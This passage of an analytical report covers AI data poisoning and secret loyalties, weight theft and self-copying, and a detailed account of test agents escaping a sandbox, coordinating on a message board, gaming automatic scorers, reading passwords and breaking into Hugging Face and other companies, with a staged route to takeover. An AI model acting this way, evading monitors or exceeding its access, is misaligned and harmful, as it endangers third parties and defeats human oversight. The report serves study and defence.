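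Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them in various ways, without looking at their weights. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best result for any method on any of the three models was 17%. Screening the training data worked better. A language model that rated samples for concern picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. But 3% is roughly 20,000 times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, so this result does little to show that screening would catch a few hundred documents in a web-scale collection.

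The loyalty was also much harder to plant than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger with a fixed response worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the training set for the loyalty contained about 60,000 conversations. The models helped the politician only through what they wrote to users. They made no plans and did not try to protect the loyalty from later training.

Kwon and colleagues also report that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model did favour that person, but the behaviour could have arisen without anyone planting it, and it falls far short of working to put that person in power.

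The catastrophic version remains conjecture, with every step after the first poisoned model untested. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research, tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty, and seize power for their principal. Its source is Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note.

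The main uncertainty is how hard it would be to plant a broad loyalty through data alone. A capable model already knows who the leading politicians and governments are, what they want and how a loyal assistant would behave, so an attacker would not have to teach it this. The author's reply to a reader of *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* accepts this, but suggests that the hard part is making the model pursue someone's interests as a goal, which may take far more poisoned data than planting a trigger. The slow training in Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports this, although their models were small. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) takes the threat seriously but argues that defenders have structural advantages.

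If the plan worked perfectly, the result would be a human coup. It would become an AI takeover only if the systems stopped serving the principal. That might well happen if the attacker couldn't test the planted loyalty thoroughly without risking discovery.

### Planted goals and accidental ones

The cloud company's agent, whose goal is to have as many machines as possible working on its own tasks, could have got that goal from a saboteur's poisoned data or from a badly designed reward. In both cases, the engineers who notice the odd charges have the same problem, and the agent has the same reasons to resist shutdown and can do the same damage.

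There is some evidence that bad tendencies can arise without an attacker. In experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained them to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights made them noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them.

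A backdoor can also arise by accident, even from a safety measure. Some developers use *inoculation prompting*, in which they pair training examples of cheating with an instruction to cheat. They hope the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger. When a fifth of the examples showed cheating under the instruction and the rest showed normal answers without it, 15.7% of the model's responses under the instruction were misaligned, compared with 6.7% after training on the cheating examples alone. Under a normal prompt the rate stayed at 4.5%, about the same as before training.

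Some detection methods work only on planted behaviour. Microsoft's scanner looks for poisoned training data that the model has memorised and for a fixed trigger, and an accidental goal may involve neither. When a goal arises by accident, there may also be no suspicious document in the training data and no culprit to catch or deter. Probes might work on both planted and accidental behaviour, but Lamerton and Roger say it is still unknown whether they would catch deceptive models that have been through adversarial training, which made the sleeper agents harder to detect.

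The attacker could also be an AI system. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI, along with states, insiders and terrorists, as a party that might tamper with training. Terrorists would probably have to rely on poisoning public data, but a misaligned system might have direct access to a developer's training data and equipment. It could use that access to give its successor the same goal, so the goal would survive even if the developers shut down the first system.

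This is the strongest link between poisoning and takeover, but it makes poisoning an amplifier rather than an enabling condition, because a successor could become misaligned without any tampering. It also doesn't explain where the first system got its goal. Balcells Obeso and colleagues have shown that a model can carry out part of the process. In their experiment, Claude wrote data that misaligned another model and got past the monitor. Claude was instructed to do this, so the result is evidence of ability, not inclination. It had also practised against the monitor many times, so developers who let AI systems prepare training data have good reason to deny those systems access to the monitor.

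## Stealing or copying a model

Anyone who wants a capable model without its developer's restraints can try to steal the weights instead of tampering with the training. A competitor can imitate the model by training another model on its answers. A misaligned model might copy its own weights to computers its developer does not control, which would make it much harder to shut down.

### What a thief gets

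*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that thieves would want a model's weights because copying them avoids the cost of training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the copy, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

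RAND put the cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. A stolen copy writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 million tokens a day, which would cost about $22 at that price. Running a thousand copies would cost about $8 million a year, which a state could easily afford but would be a serious expense for most criminals. A thief running a single copy would pay more per token, because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes and need many specialised chips however little work the model does.

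Someone who steals a model does not get the staff who developed it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats know-how as a separate target, spread across code, documents and people's heads. Without that know-how, the thief has a model that does not improve while competitors release better ones. But removing the model's tendency to refuse requests takes little skill, as the many "abliterated" open-weight models show.

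The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. A developer can ban a customer, block a new jailbreak or withdraw a model, but none of this affects a stolen copy. This helps a criminal but also endangers them, because if the model is misaligned, nobody with the developer's records and tools is watching for signs of it.

Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a group used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. Anthropic still had the weights and could cut the group off.

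### Imitation through queries

The industry's name for training a model on another model's answers is distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
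| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools as an agent |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces training examples of step-by-step thinking. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Resellers helped the companies get around Anthropic's ban on commercial use in China. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

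This account comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since developers routinely distil their own models.

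Unlike a thief who has the weights, an imitator needs a good model of its own, the computing power to train it and staff with the skills to do so. Imitation therefore mostly helps companies that are already close to the frontier. The immediate harm is commercial. Imitation raises the risk of takeover only slightly, by spreading abilities to developers who may not add the same safeguards.

### RAND's security levels

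RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and bribed employees to an armed break-in. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND then sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them, and defined a security level (SL) for each category:

| Level | Attacks it should probably stop |
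|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and experienced hackers' untargeted ones |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions |

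The categories describe operations, so the same hackers can fall into a lower one when they are not trying very hard. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At a billion bits per second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the hardware allowed only a million bits per second, copying them would take

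1.6 × 10¹³ / 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days.

Defenders would have six months to notice.

Developers say less about the security level they have reached than about the one they aim for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lists protection of model weights as a common element. These policies are plans, so they don't show that the protection works.

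In 2025 Anthropic adopted its "ASL-3" standard, which it describes as suitable against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The standard resembles RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, except that a footnote Anthropic changed in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy requires Anthropic's security to protect against insiders too and recommends SL4 for the industry.

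*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that leading AI companies are at roughly SL3. If so, most criminals would fail to steal the weights, but a capable state would probably succeed if it made a serious effort. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The lack of more known cases is only slightly reassuring, because many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

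### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until anyone can download an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' release dates using an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's weights had been public for 29 of those days, so someone who stole Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would have been ahead for 64 days.

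More generally, the thief's advantage in days is

A = L − s

where L is the time from a closed model's public release until an open-weight model matches it, and s is how long after the release the theft happens. If the thief steals the model before its release, s is negative. L is longer for hacking than for general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Using 64 days for general ability and 195 days (six and a half months) for hacking gives:

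| Time of theft | Advantage in general ability | Advantage in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before release | 154 days | 285 days |
| Day of release | 64 days | 195 days |
| 60 days after release | 4 days | 135 days |

The 195 days may be a little high. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three simulated networks built to test hacking. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi's weights came out about five months later, in November. The general figure, however, may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private ones may be a better guide. Equal scores also don't guarantee that two models are equally good at the task a thief wants done.

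These lags are measured from the public release of a closed model, but developers can have better models that they have not released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that is more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Competitors can't query an unreleased model to imitate it, so open-weight developers may take longer to catch up. If a developer kept a model to itself for a year before anyone released its equal, a thief who took it on the first day could be ahead for 365 + 64 = 429 days.

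### From theft to takeover

Theft could contribute to an AI takeover if the thieves removed a capable model's safeguards and gave it wide powers. A thief might run thousands of copies as unmonitored agents with access to money and computers. If the model were misaligned, the thief would have created several of the conditions for a takeover without meaning to; otherwise, any power gained would go to the thief.

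Much of this can happen without theft, because anyone can download an open-weight model. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The model appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it restricted to trusted defenders because of similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but their result is consistent with an evaluation of the previous version by the safety non-profit SaferAI. That version refused none of SaferAI's hacking and dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

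Stealing a model that has been on sale for several months therefore adds little to the risk of takeover. Stealing the most capable unreleased model could add much more, because no free substitute exists and the developer may still be testing whether it is safe. Theft amplifies the risk in that case, especially if the thief publishes the weights.

Theft might also increase the risk of takeover by pushing developers to hurry. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and plans to spend three of them on safety tests. If a competitor steals its best model, the developer loses its lead and may cut the tests short. But a developer that never discovers the theft has no reason to hurry, and one that does may stop to improve its security first. The competitor also still lacks the know-how to build the next model, unless it stole that too. This argument rests on incentives, not on any measured effect.

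### Models that copy themselves

A misaligned model that expected its developer to shut it down would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere. But an agent normally can't access its own weights, which are stored on the developer's servers. The agent's software only exchanges text with those servers. To copy itself, the agent would have to break into the servers and move terabytes of data without anyone noticing, just as a human thief would. It would then need to rent or hijack suitable computers and keep the copy running.

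AISI tested these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (2025). Given ten attempts, the best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and extract weights from weakly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (end of 2025), AISI recorded success rates above 60% for two newer models but still considered self-copying unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

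An agent that usually succeeds at each step may still fail at the whole task. If it needed four steps, had a 60% chance at each and got only one try, it would succeed 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. But an agent that nobody noticed could keep trying, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones AISI tested. AISI's results are a warning sign about what models can do when told to, but they provide no evidence that a model would try to escape unprompted.

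Any agent with an internet connection can download the weights of an open-weight model, which removes the hardest step in copying it. The developer's security does not prevent this. A misaligned closed model could also download an open-weight model to work for it, but would have to train that model to share its goal.

Self-copying is a strong amplifier because it would defeat the simplest remedy, switching the system off. It is not an enabling condition, because a system could stay in power without a hidden copy if its owners never tried to stop it or depended on it too much to do so. A copy on rented machines would not be close to decisive power either. The developer would still have the same model and far more computers to run it on, and cloud companies could look for the copy and cut it off. Like any other stolen model, the copy would also fall behind newer models within months, unless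 it could improve itself or steal a newer one.

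## When the AI system is the intruder

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. Anthropic and Google have since disclosed similar but smaller incidents. Commentators disagree about whether these events show ordinary negligence or misalignment. One person who investigated the break-in wrote that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

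### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to learn how much harm it could do and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The agents also ran without the instructions OpenAI's products include telling them to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. OpenAI later found that restoring the product software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside the task.

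With those safeguards off, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. But the agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI gave them all a shared password and access to an internal service that stored packages.

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR.

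Persistence became a problem because some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from this group. Task for task, an unsolved one was

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work for longer. An agent that gave up easily would have failed the task and done no harm.

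### Warning signs from May to July

The agents had been finding ways around the sandbox for two months before the attack, some of them in training and others in tests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task needs files from the internet tries to get online through the package service and fails |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in the service, asking other agents for a missing file |
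| 13 May | More agents find the notes and add their own, creating a message board |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity at about the same time |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
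| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service crash |
| 5 July | Staff discover the administrator break-in and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |

OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Its staff repaired the flaws they had found and stopped giving new agents the shared password. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first board existed, which probably made its agents quicker to build another.

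### The break-in

Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They set up a new message board the same day. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Platformer reports that the investigators found most agents that joined were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, although people had assumed they were after the test's answers. The investigators also found that these agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

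On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access codes exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined exposed codes with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours of taking control of one part of one system, they had administrator access to several groups of linked machines. By the end of 13 July they had run commands on 41 server processes and copied four private collections of source code.

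Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, though it did not know whose system it was. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained attack code. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

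On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert at OpenAI led staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. They had found a key and some code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. That day agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they compared stolen access codes with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

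California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own alert came first. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect them with the break-in at Hugging Face. By the time of the alert, agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days and the break-in had been over for six days.

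The damage was limited. The agents took some internal data and many passwords from Hugging Face, which had to replace the passwords and rebuild machines. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. The agents changed one private collection of code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached users. They also misused an account at another company and a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

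### Incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

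These models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor running the tests, had left the connection open. Claude mostly took the real computers it found for part of the exercise, and the three models behaved differently when signs appeared that they were not:

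| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea |
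| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins that The Wall Street Journal had reported. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. This too happened during tests that Irregular ran, and because of an internet connection that should not have existed. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found exposed ones in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said that her team had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

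In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised. The institute advises caution because its test design partly enabled the behaviour and it saw only a few events under unusual conditions. It also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that were more severe than it had expected.

Totals of these incidents are hard to interpret. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.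 The two counts use different definitions, and neither includes the number of tests without an incident. Companies also find more incidents when they look harder. Anthropic found all of its cases within two days of starting to look, and the earliest had happened in April.

### Was it an engineering failure?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blames the Hugging Face incident on neglected engineering basics. The security company Recorded Future calls it a failure of governance. OpenAI's account supports both explanations. Hundreds of agents shared one password, and the sandbox depended on a service with undiscovered flaws. Staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI has since required stronger isolation for risky tests, and is drawing up rules on who must be told about misbehaving agents and who can stop a test.

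California takes the same view in its lawsuit of 16 November. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. It wants a court to order changes and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

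Scott Alexander and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the attack is an example of misalignment. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concedes that OpenAI may have botched the test environment. But he explains that early language models mostly imitated people, whereas developers now also train agents to succeed at tasks. An agent trained this way may come to pursue success by means its developers never wanted, and he considers the attack a textbook example.

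Weak containment let the agents get out, and OpenAI's review of the research model's training fairly directly explains why they kept trying. In one training case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a website show a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more as one of the training runs went on, so they already had the habit before the test began.

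*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real training tasks that models could cheat on. The resulting model tended to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated all the results of the trained model's actions, so the experiment shows what the trained model would attempt, not what it could achieve. Anthropic also chose the 80 tasks for their faults, and such tasks would make up a much smaller share of a normal training run.

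Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed as well. On 30 July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later it blamed operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had good reason to prefer its first explanation, so the change is some evidence for the second, although the company was still investigating.

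Khlaaf's side can reply that impossible tasks and rewards for cheating are themselves engineering failures. That seems right, and it makes the two readings compatible, since poor engineering can produce a misaligned system and then fail to contain it. How basic the engineering is remains in dispute. OpenAI points out that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in April, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and still missed some. The independent investigators warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

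Recorded Future's reading is compatible with Alexander's for the same reason. OpenAI's system was misaligned, and OpenAI also governed it badly. Better governance would have ended the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but it would not have changed the model's tendencies.

### A hacking tool that did as it was told?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that a hacking tool did what people had set it up to do. OpenAI had asked for hacking, removed the filters against it and rewarded persistence. On this view, people who say the AI "went rogue" are attributing a motive to a machine that was carrying out its instructions.

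Alexander answers that misaligned systems were always going to carry out instructions. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by turning the whole world into paperclips. OpenAI asked its agents to exploit a particular flaw in one program, and nobody wanted them to attack another company. That makes the agents misaligned, and OpenAI itself describes their behaviour that way.

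The other companies' incidents also provide some evidence against Newport's view. Gemini and Anthropic's research model were on hacking tests too, and both stopped when they realised their targets were real. If an instruction to hack were enough to explain the behaviour, they would have carried on. The comparison is rough, because the tests differed and there were only a few incidents, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from its three. Newport's description fits some of Anthropic's runs better than it fits OpenAI's. Claude had been told that everything it could reach was a simulation, and an obedient tool would have behaved much as Claude did, at least until the evidence to the contrary built up.

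But Alexander's reading is very broad. It would also count a program as misaligned if it deleted the wrong files because someone worded a command badly, which few people would worry about. Alexander also reports Samuel Hammond's narrower distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents at OpenAI misbehaved, but they used the internet from inside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI doesn't describe them copying weights or resisting when its staff ended the tests. By Hammond's standard, the headlines about "rogue" agents were exaggerated.

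The difference may not matter much legally. A public-interest group had already sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group relies on a California law that took effect in January. The law stops a defendant from pleading that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit.

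### Does the story suit OpenAI?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warns that alarming stories benefit the company that tells them. A model that can get past a company's strong defences is an impressive product, and OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. In its technical report, OpenAI also urges other organisations to make more use of AI for defence, which it sells.

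This is a good reason to check OpenAI's account, and others have been able to check parts of it. Before it knew that OpenAI was involved, Hugging Face had concluded that its attacker was an autonomous agent system. METR and Redwood Research investigated without payment and read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Their findings were more disturbing than OpenAI's first announcement, which had not revealed how many agents took part. In its technical report, OpenAI also plays down the incident in places, for example by calling it "an outlier scenario". The publicity has so far brought the company a subpoena and two lawsuits.

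The independent investigators, however, relied on records that OpenAI supplied, nearly all covering 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards and the extent of the damage. Alexander suggests a less flattering motive for OpenAI's confession than Thickstun does. OpenAI may have confessed because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and would have traced it anyway. If so, similar incidents with less alert victims may never have come to light. Alexander and Soares's argument depends on what the agents did, which neither motive would change.

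### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, wrote after the investigation that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating known to researchers six months earlier. Typically, a single agent had edited the tests its program was supposed to pass, or read an answer file it was not supposed to see. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked for days on a shared plan to cheat. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some ended their own attempts early to gather information for the rest.

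Cotra's figure is therefore an impression, without units, of how far agents' behaviour had moved in half a year in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. It is not a 50% probability of takeover, nor does it mean that half the work of taking over had been done.

She also forecast that leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months. This is a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company, from which agents could keep pursuing their own ends without the staff knowing. She did not forecast a takeover in that time.

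A headline can fit "50%", "takeover" and "six months", but not what the 50% compares or what is due in six months. Without that context, readers can mistake the figure for a probability and the forecast for a deadline for the end of human control. Even people who had read the whole post misunderstood it. One asked how the takeover would happen, listed nanotechnology, a robot coup and nuclear weapons among the options, and objected that most of them would not exist in six months. Cotra added a longer explanation soon afterwards.

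Her route to a takeover runs through the AI company itself, and the incident supports the early steps much better than the later ones:

| Step | Support from the incident |
|---|---|
| Agents set up a hidden foothold inside an AI company | Partial: they repeatedly gained administrator access, but made little effort to hide from people |
| They weaken the systems meant to find and remove them | Slight: they obtained passwords for a monitoring tool after it had already raised the alarm |
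| They draw newer and more capable models into the group and keep them loyal to it | Slight: agents running on another model used what earlier agents had left behind |
| The company hands over so much work that the group controls it and the models it develops | None |
| Governments and armed forces depend on those models, and the group seizes power | None |

The evidence is strongest for the first step. Agents had administrator control of the package service for nine days before OpenAI's staff discovered it on 5 July. The staff rebuilt the service, but agents gained administrator control again on 13 July and, with the leftover key, on 19 July. No single agent had to keep running, because each could pick up where others had stopped. But the agents were so active that they crashed the service they depended on, which was likely to draw attention.

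The second step has since gained some support. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. That shows ability, but it falls far short of agents protecting a lasting foothold.

For the third step, agents would have to influence how the company trains its next model. The closest event in the incident was accidental. OpenAI trained the research model in an environment where earlier agents had left a message board. Nobody has found agents trying to pass on a goal to their successors. The fourth step, handing over more work to agents, depends more on people than on the agents. OpenAI stopped using the research model altogether after the incident, though competition could push companies to hand over more work. For the fifth step, governments would also have to make the mistake of handing over more work.

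Progress along part of such a route is weak evidence about the chance of reaching the end. Suppose the first step were certain and each of the other four had a 50% chance once the one before it had happened. The chance of a takeover by this route would be 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. These numbers are invented, and the incident provides little evidence about which is closer to the truth, because it bears mainly on the first step, which both calculations assume has happened.

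Cotra's strongest point is that the agents focused on the automatic scorer and, she thinks, could easily have hidden much better from human investigators if they had tried. The next group might try, and then there might not be another warning as clear as this one. Training could make that more likely if, as Gleave worried, punishing bad behaviour teaches a model to hide it. Anthropic took this seriously enough to modify its new monitor for training so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

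OpenAI calculates that the monitor it has since installed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging for agents that write down their plans, as these did. But OpenAI research published in November found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The incident is only a warning sign in the chain of conditions for a takeover, since OpenAI shut the agents down and they kept none of the access they had gained. It is also a real case in which ordinary training, with no attacker involved, gave a capable system a goal its developers did not want. The routes through injected text, poisoned data and stolen weights all lacked such a case. The goal was a high score on a test, and the agents pursued access only as far as it seemed to help with that. Cotra's forecast is really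 about whether agents with longer tasks would pursue access further, and its six months run out at the end of February 2027.

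## Serious harm that needs no takeover

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a test score and did limited damage. People who attack with similar systems may want money, state secrets or control of a country. If criminals used AI to shut down a region's hospitals for a week, patients could die even though no AI system had gained any power. A debate that considers only AI takeover and minor security problems leaves out this kind of harm.

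### Attacks by people using AI

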